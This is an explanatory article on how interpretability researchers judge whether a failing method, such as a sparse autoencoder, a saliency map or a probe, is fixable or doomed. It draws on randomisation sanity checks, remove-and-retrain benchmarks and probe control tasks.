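# Fixable or doomed: how interpretability researchers can judge a failing method

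## What a failing interpretability method is, and why failure is hard to read

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine a network's behaviour, but nobody specifies what any of them is for. An interpretability method turns those numbers, or the activity they produce on a particular input, into an explanation that a person can read. Researchers have proposed many such methods since the early 2010s. Quite a few looked promising at first and then disappointed, so researchers had to decide whether to keep repairing them or drop them.

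In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team faced that decision about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a network's internal activity into separate and ideally meaningful pieces. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that a far simpler tool had detected harmful requests better than SAEs, and that the team would cut back its basic research on them. They did not call the method finished. They wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", so they made no confident prediction about which flaws future SAEs would keep. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga reviewed several other disappointments with SAEs but remained hopeful about them.

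### Five families of method

A **saliency map** is meant to highlight the parts of one input, such as a photograph, that mattered to a network's output. In the simplest version, the researcher computes a gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "dog", for example, would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that even a good map doesn't show how the network represents those pixels or uses them from layer to layer.

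In **feature visualisation**, a program starts with random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until the image strongly activates one unit of the network, such as a single artificial neuron. Single-unit analysis has the same aim, but it collects the real inputs that activate the unit most. Researchers take the results of either method to show what the unit detects, which assumes that it detects one thing.

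To build a **probe**, a researcher records a layer's activations (the numbers it produces) on many inputs, labels each input for some property, such as whether a word is a noun, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy supports the claim that the activations contain the information in readable form. Accuracy alone does not support the stronger claim people often want to make, that the network uses the information.

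**Circuit discovery** starts with a behaviour and a set of prompts that produce it. In a well-known case, a language model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The researcher disables components one at a time, or replaces their activations with values from a different prompt, and checks whether the answer changes. The result is a circuit, a small part of the network that the researcher claims carries out the behaviour.

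**Sparse autoencoders** grew out of a difficulty with single neurons. Many neurons are *polysemantic*: as Barez and colleagues describe, they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Perhaps the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in the space of activations, with only a few in use at any moment. An SAE tries to find those directions from unlabelled activations. For an activation vector *h*, it computes

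z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

and training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here *z* is a list of numbers, usually several times longer than *h*, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each entry of *z* is a latent, and the matching column of *D* is its direction. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction of *h*. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of *z*, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Counting the active entries would be more direct, but gradient-based training can't use a count because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Designers usually hold the columns of *D* at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking *z* and scaling up *D* without making *z* sparser. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries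 of *z*.

A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a latent most and gives it a label, such as "Arabic text". The ambitious claim is that the latents are the concepts the network itself uses. But the loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, and Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat recovering any real underlying structure as a separate outcome that needs its own test.

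### What a negative result counts against

Suppose a researcher searches an SAE for a latent that tracks harmful intent and finds none. To expect one, the researcher had to assume that the network represents harmful intent as a concept, that it does so along a single direction, that the direction is present in the chosen layer, that the SAE saw enough relevant text, and that its training went well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the layer, the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the dataset as possible reasons why a clean feature doesn't appear. Smith and colleagues offered two nearly opposite explanations of their result. The first is that the network has no single concept of harmful intent, so the SAE was working as intended and the simpler tool had picked up a mixture of many concepts. The second is that the concept is there and the SAE is bad at learning it.

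The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem early in the twentieth century in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. A hypothesis in physics yields a prediction only when combined with many others, including the theory of the instruments. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. Duhem's example was Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's measurement showed the reverse, and many took this as refuting the particle theory. Duhem replied that the fault might lie in an assumption about the forces acting on the particles, and that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit the measurement if they had wanted to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the source of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than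 to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

A failure may reveal little about its cause, as the orbits of two planets show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts that when Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. This led them to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was off too, so they tried the same repair and named the new planet Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly lasted until Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's theory. Even the repair that succeeded, the one that found Neptune, had protected a false theory. Likewise, a successful fix to an interpretability method is weaker evidence for the method's basic idea than it seems at the time.

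Interpretability researchers are somewhat better placed than Duhem's physicist because they can test some of their assumptions separately. They can retrain a network from a new starting point, scramble its weights, or build a small network in which they planted the answer. They cannot do this for every assumption. For example, they cannot check an SAE against the true list of concepts inside a large language model, because nobody has that list, if one exists.

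*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on evidence for claims about models' self-explanations, argues that a failed test supports only the conclusion "not established", and only for the intervention, site in the network, intervention strength and outcome measure tested. This seems right for single tests, but applied without limit it would prevent researchers from ever rejecting a method, since there is always another site to try. Smith and colleagues more sensibly looked at the overall record. They did not treat any single negative result as a strong reason to change course, but they were troubled by how few compelling successes they found, because a real advance should have made successes easier to find.

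### Six diagnoses

The blame for a failure can fall in at least six places, and each allows a different repair.

| Diagnosis | Repair it allows | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little scale or data | A larger run, or data closer to the intended use | The score on the stated claim keeps rising with scale and has not levelled off |
| The optimiser misses the objective's optimum | Another starting point, training schedule or encoder, with the same objective | A planted correct answer has a lower loss than the answer training found |
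| The objective rewards the wrong thing | A new loss or constraint | A wrong answer has a lower loss than the planted correct one |
| An assumption about networks is false | None that keeps the basic idea; a new idea or a weaker claim | Failure survives changes of scale, optimiser and objective, or direct evidence contradicts the assumption |
| The method is used for the wrong job | A different task for the same method | It loses where simpler tools suffice and wins where they have nothing to offer |
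| The test itself is faulty | A better test, then a rerun | The test gives unstable scores, or cannot rank a known good result above a known bad one |

Researchers are most tempted to blame a failure on insufficient scale, because they can do so without giving anything up. But they need evidence that scale improves the quantity that matters. An SAE's reconstruction may improve steadily with size while its latents get no closer to anything real. Training data can also explain only part of a failure. Extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap that the DeepMind team had found.

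A small calculation shows how a method can fail because of its objective. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions of length one, at right angles. Every dog is an animal, so a text about a dog activates both, each with strength 1. A dictionary with one latent per concept incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ on that text. If the "dog" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation alone, with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. This second dictionary reconstructs the activation equally well with a lower penalty, but its "animal" latent does not activate on dogs. Researchers call this *absorption*. More compute would not fix it, since a better optimiser would only find the lower-penalty dictionary more reliably.

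Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, generalises this reasoning by asking whether odd behaviour in an SAE reflects the network or a distortion that the SAE imposes. He derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. One is that no latent switches on only while another is active, which rules out the accurate "dog" latent above. Several known oddities, including absorption, therefore follow from the objective. Cui et al. (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, repair the objective by reweighting the loss to put more emphasis on the underlying features, and report latents that are easier to interpret.

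All of this assumes that training gets near the optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features, such as "dog" within "animal". None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged features as the theory of the optimum would suggest. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature (1 is a perfect match, and Plascencia required 0.95). These results suggest a problem with the optimiser, but the runs covered only ten of 165 planned settings, and the merging result is established only for two features. Dorrell finds that real SAEs satisfy his conditions on their training data but increasingly fail them on more distant data. The optimiser may therefore cause the failure in one setting and the objective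 in another, and fixing one may reveal a problem with the other.

The clearest example of a false assumption is that each neuron detects one thing. Some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a sharper synthetic image won't reveal a single thing they detect. SAEs assume that concepts are straight directions and that few are active at once, but some researchers now look for curved or multidimensional structures instead.

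A method can appear to fail because the test is unreliable, so the test is worth checking first. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of quality scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He checked whether each score stayed stable when he reran it on an unchanged SAE, whether it tracked the truth on artificial SAEs, and whether it distinguished between different stages of training. Two of the scores failed more than one of these checks, and he advises against using them. Poor results on those two scores are therefore weak evidence against an SAE design.

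One kind of failure can occur in any of the table's categories. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes ordinary estimation error from *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More data of the same kind cannot show which explanation is correct. The paper suggests narrowing the class of acceptable explanations or testing the network in new ways, usually through more targeted interventions.

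### Fixable or doomed, for which claim?

A method is *fixable* for a stated claim if some change of scale, data, optimiser or objective could bring it to meet that claim while keeping its basic idea. It is *doomed* for that claim if it cannot meet it because the basic idea is false. Both words need a stated claim because a method can be sound for one claim and doomed for a stronger one. For example, a probe may be good evidence that a network's activations contain some information, yet be unable, on its own, to show that the network uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of claim about a feature, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation.

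Researchers first hoped that SAE latents would turn out to be the model's true concepts. Smith and colleagues judged current SAEs to be far from this and doubted whether such concepts exist. If they don't, no loss function will find them. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique on Stanford University's website, adds that more than one dictionary can fit even with perfect reconstruction and a fixed level of sparsity, and that the conditions that would guarantee a single answer are unlikely to hold in practice. This doesn't prove that the claim about true concepts is doomed, since extra assumptions might single out one dictionary, but somebody would have to supply and defend those assumptions.

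The other claim is that an SAE is a good search tool, which researchers can use to find concepts to check by other means. For this purpose, a second dictionary that fits equally well does little harm and may reveal something new. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this distinction to explain SAEs' mixed record. They argue that SAEs have mostly underperformed on tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, but have done well where the researcher is trying to find the concept, as in "what makes people click on a headline?" One reason for the poor results is that an SAE's output contains no more information about the text than the activations it came from, so with ample labelled data a classifier on the latents cannot beat the best classifier on the activations. Sparse latents might still carry over better to unfamiliar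 data, as the DeepMind team had hoped.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) links this modest view to constructive empiricism, the position in philosophy of science that one may accept a theory because it predicts well, without believing its claims about things nobody can observe. A verdict also depends on which version of the method is being judged. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, written after another negative study, argues that some future form of SAE may prove useful, but that this is no reason to think well of current ones.

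This may be too lenient on a method's defenders, who can retreat to a weaker claim after every failure, since almost anything is useful for something. The philosopher Imre Lakatos saw that kind of retreat as a sign of a research programme in decline. Researchers can guard against it by fixing the claim and its test before they see the result, and by holding the modest claim to a real standard too. For example, the claim that SAEs are a good search tool would fail if methods that need fewer resources found equally good leads. The DeepMind team did find SAEs useful for spotting misleading patterns in its own dataset, but conceded that, given more time, it could plausibly have found them without SAEs.

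## Randomisation tests of saliency maps

Researchers use a saliency map to claim that the pixels it marks mattered to a particular network's output. If that is true, the map should depend on the network, so replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers should usually change the map. This is one of the easiest interpretability tests to run, but researchers have argued since 2018 about what it proves.

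Four methods come up repeatedly below. Let S(x) be the network's score for one class, such as "dog", on an image x.

- The gradient map is ∂S/∂x, the sensitivity of the score to each pixel.
- Guided backpropagation computes the same gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input.
- GradCAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map.
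- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x̄ (usually black) to x, then multiplies by the difference: (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the map after each step. They also randomised each layer separately, with the others intact. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

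The tests used Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and small networks trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST). Spearman's rank correlation measured how closely two maps agreed on the order of the pixels' importance. It was calculated both with and without the signs of the values. The ImageNet maps were also compared using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of visual resemblance, and by the directions of their edges. Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all of these measures.

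The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. On Inception v3, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture of a bird with every weight randomised as it did with the trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high, but the correlation between signed values dropped to zero almost immediately.

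### Why the failing maps had looked right

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly like the maps from guided backpropagation. In a photo of a bird, the edges mostly belong to the bird, so a person who expects the network to rely on the bird sees a bird in the map and takes this as confirmation. The same mistake could happen in medicine. When the team applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, the maps from the trained network and from a fully randomised copy were virtually indistinguishable.

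They also worked out how a network with random weights can produce edges. Take a network with one 3×3 filter w that slides over the image, followed by ReLUs and a sum. Let a = 1 where a ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), with k and l each running over −1, 0, 1

The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring ReLUs are active. In a flat patch of sky, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

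The outline in integrated gradients has a simpler source, the factor (x − x̄), which doesn't depend on the weights. With a black baseline, this factor is the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues first reported their results in a workshop paper, to which Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already objected in a reply, *A Note about*. Sundararajan and Taly attributed the apparent failure of integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis: ignoring the signs of the pixels' scores, and counting pixels that match the baseline and therefore score zero in any network. When they corrected both, the maps of the trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

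In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) then removed the factor. On Inception, this roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, integrated gradients responded to randomisation with or without the factor. The failure looks fixable, but without the factor, the values no longer add up to the change in the network's output between baseline and image, which was one of the method's advantages.

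### The objection that the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted that a useful map must depend on the network, but argued that the 2018 experiments had not shown guided backpropagation to be independent of it. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network that preserves the image reasonably well will also produce a map that highlights the digit, so the two maps agree even if the saliency method is perfect. Yona and Greenfeld suspected a similar problem with ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and centred.

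They put this in terms of causal inference. The researcher wants to know the effect of the choice of network (trained or random) on the map. But the task influences both the trained network and the images on which the researcher compares the maps, so it is a confounder, a common cause that can distort the comparison. The standard remedy is to compare within each task and then average:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

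In this formula, S is the saliency map rather than the class score, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case restricted to natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason for that restriction, so they built tasks in which the trained network has to rely on parts of the input that a random network would not single out.

In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. On a whole digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. Next, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Each network could succeed only by using one object and ignoring the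 other, so the researchers knew which object its map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right one. Finally, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the same group of classes. After they fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy, both methods highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from the network before fine-tuning covered both pictures.

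Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation, and that a carefully run version may be too easy to pass to separate existing methods. Their objection seems right in that guided backpropagation, unlike an edge detector, does depend on the network. But they judged the maps by eye, which had misled people originally, and they compared whole networks. A method that responds only to the early layers could pass such a comparison, since training changes those layers too. When Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, randomised another ImageNet network (VGG-16) from the top down, guided backpropagation and several related methods again barely responded to the upper layers. A proof covered later shows why some of these methods have to behave this way.

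### What top-down randomisation leaves in place

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests that ranked saliency methods differently. In the first, Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to cover the regions that each map ranked highest, then measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, did clearly better than the gradient and integrated gradients. The randomisation test reversed this order.

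One reason is that noise can improve a method's test result. SSIM contains a term for how much two maps vary together, and Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps that don't vary in opposite directions, expected SSIM is lowest when this term is zero. A map of pure random noise therefore gets a near-perfect result on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so noise may account for part of their good result.

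The other reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the output can't respond to it either, whatever the upper layers are, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights centred on zero. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 6%. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map hardly changed either, which was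 the correct result given that correlation.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the map. Among methods that pass, a larger change doesn't mean a better map. They admit that their covering test also has flaws, since a photo with blurred patches is unlike anything the network saw in training.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to get around that flaw with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with the saliency method and replaced the top-ranked share with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. If the method found the pixels that carry the information,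 accuracy should fall sharply. As controls, they removed either random pixels or the pixels marked by a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

With 90% of pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet network was right only 0.5% of the time, but retrained networks reached 63.53%. Most of the accuracy lost in the usual deletion test thus came from showing the network images unlike those it was trained on. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after 90% of the pixels are removed, averaged over five training runs. Lower accuracy is better for the saliency method.

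| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% |
| At random | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal, including the gradient, which had passed both randomisation tests. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad add noise to the image 15 times and compute a map each time. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared maps, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did no better than random removal. Squaring a single map moves strongly negative pixels to the top of the ranking, and this alone brought the basic methods slightly ahead of random removal.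 Discarding the signs therefore helped here, although it had made integrated gradients appear to fail in the randomisation test.

A better ROAR score does not necessarily mean that a saliency map contains more information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) blurred finished saliency maps and ran ROAR again. Blurring uses only the map, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's biases. Across unblurred methods, the smoothness of the map alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy. These results make it less certain that the gradient is a fixable method, even though combining the same raw maps differently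 had turned a result worse than chance into a very strong one.

In their simplest experiment, they removed 90% of each image in a dataset of bird photos, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. They used no saliency method or any other information about a network to choose what to remove. Accuracy after retraining was 61.95% with scattered pixels removed and 5.33% with a rectangle removed. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a large block can hide the whole bird.

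Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels all over the image. Some of their advantage may therefore come from the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues don't show that shape explains all of it, and a map that correctly marks a whole object will also be smooth. A fairer control would remove random regions as smooth as the map under test. ROAR also trains a new network, which may rely on pixels that the original one ignored. It therefore measures what information is left in the images more directly than it measures what the original network used.

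### Planted bugs

A more direct test is to build a network with a known fault and check whether the maps reveal it. In their 2020 tests, Adebayo and colleagues pasted birds onto a sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. It classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background. The saliency methods generally marked the background.

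The maps were worse at revealing other faults. When the team flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. Maps for clothing images also looked similar whether the network was trained for clothing or for quite different tasks, although their pixel rankings were mostly unrelated.

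The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, using gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated-gradients maps. Participants rated whether they would recommend the classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. The median ratings for the three methods, in that order, were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound network and 2, 2 and 3 for the network that relied on backgrounds, which some people still recommended. Participants firmly rejected the other faulty networks, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without a map.

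The researchers in that study knew which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the shortcut is unknown. They added one of three cues to the training images for one class: a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. Saliency maps revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers examined images containing them, but were less effective for the blur. On images without the cue, which may be all an engineer has if they don't suspect a problem, the maps of faulty and normal networks did not differ enough to reveal the fault. The maps also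 marked a cue in some cases where the network did not use it.

In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been told about possible cues could not identify the faulty network with any of the methods. Among those who had been told, the study found evidence of benefit only from a method that tests a concept the user names in advance, and only for visible cues. SmoothGrad, the one saliency method in the study, did not help either group. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some of them may detect unknown cues after all.

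### How much weight a failure can bear

Researchers still run the weight test. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects crop diseases from photos of leaves. Randomising the final classifier left GradCAM's map with a rank correlation of 0.39 with the original, compared with 0.75 for SmoothGrad's. Randomising earlier layers as well lowered SmoothGrad's correlation to between 0.20 and 0.32. SmoothGrad had located the diseased spots better, but the paper warns readers to discount that advantage because much of SmoothGrad's map reflects the image rather than what the classifier learned. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also reports the test, because a method can do well at locating objects, and even in deletion tests, while being largely independent of the network.

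A failure rules out a specific claim. If randomising layers changes the network's behaviour and should change the correct map, but the map stays the same, then the map cannot show what the network learned in those layers. More images or a sharper rendering won't help. Whether the method is doomed for that claim depends on where the insensitivity comes from. In integrated gradients it came from a factor that researchers can remove, whereas in guided backpropagation it comes from the rule that defines the method, and removing that rule gives back the plain gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of this. One of the three detectors it tested, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation behaved like the gradient on it and passed.

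A saliency method can fail a randomisation test because the test is flawed. The correct map may be the same for the trained and randomised networks, as with a lone digit on a black background. Randomising a layer may barely affect the output, as in ResNet-34. The similarity measure can also mislead. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a checkerboard pattern in one detector's maps raised SSIM even as the pattern moved across the image. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map appeared to fail the test, with a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, but the top tenth of its regions overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Before dropping a method, a researcher should check how much the network's output changed, use more than one similarity measure, and repeat the test on a task where the correct map changes.

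Passing a randomisation test proves much less than failing one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to such methods, calls both tests necessary but not sufficient, and they are necessary only where the correct map would change. Random noise passes easily. Gradient maps also pass, yet they did not let people reliably reject a network that relied on the background. A researcher who wants to use maps to find hidden shortcuts should therefore plant shortcuts and test whether users can find them without being told about them.

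## Random controls for probes and sparse autoencoders

The randomisation test for saliency maps replaces the network's weights with random values and leaves the method unchanged. Probes and SAEs are themselves trained, so researchers can randomise the labels or part of the method as well as the network. These controls test different claims, and much of the argument about SAEs comes from treating one control as a test of another's claim.

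### What a probe can learn by itself

Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activations with 97% accuracy. The model may have parsed the sentence, or the probe may have identified each word from the activations and memorised from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples that, say, "dog" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

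They proposed a *control task* that a probe can solve only by memorising. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting such tags, so accuracy on them measures how well the probe can memorise word by word. *Selectivity* is the difference:

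selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the 1,000-unit probe does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize a probe, slightly lowered the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity, to 4.1. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the same kind was more accurate on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

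Selectivity can also change the conclusion about the network, because comparing accuracy alone with an untrained network can underrate a trained layer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network, which makes the second layer look barely better than no training. But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something ELMo learned.

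*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. There was already reason to doubt this, because the same probe memorised more easily from some of ELMo's layers than from others. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems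 right, because it doesn't show that the information is missing.

### Counting bits instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations x, but only Alice has the labels y, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ) to each correct label, the labels cost

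−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits

Bob also needs the probe, so the total number of bits sent has to account for it. One way is to count the bits needed to send its weights. An easier way is to send the labels in batches. Alice sends the first 0.1% without compression, then both of them train a probe on that batch and use it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the activations follow a simple rule, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits. If the probe memorises instead, the labels of new words still take many bits, because it can't predict them until it has been trained on those words.

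On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones. When Voita and Titov counted the bits needed to encode the probe's weights along with the tags, the total was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. At ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still took fewer bits (163 kilobits against 267). Hewitt and Liang had to tune their probes to get good selectivity, while Voita and Titov's code lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings.

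### From "the information is there" to "the network uses it"

A short code still doesn't show that the network uses the property. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, a probe can find a property that the activations merely inherit from the word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the input. One response is *amnesic probing*: remove the property from the activations and check whether the network's own predictions change. If a linear probe finds the property along a direction w of length one, the simplest removal is

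h′ = h − (w · h)w

After researchers remove the direction a probe found, a new probe may find the property along another, so they usually have to repeat the removal. Removing any direction does some damage, so they need another random control, in which they remove the same number of random directions and compare the damage. If removing the property's directions harms performance on a task no more than removing random ones, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the property for that task. The network may still use it, because other parts sometimes compensate for what is missing.

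Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching a state into another run would succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat it, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

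Probing is an example of a fixable method. Researchers still train a small classifier on activations, but they no longer infer from high accuracy that "the network knows grammar". They can instead claim that a probe of limited size reads more from a given layer than it could get from a named shortcut. They need a removal test before they can say whether the network uses that information.

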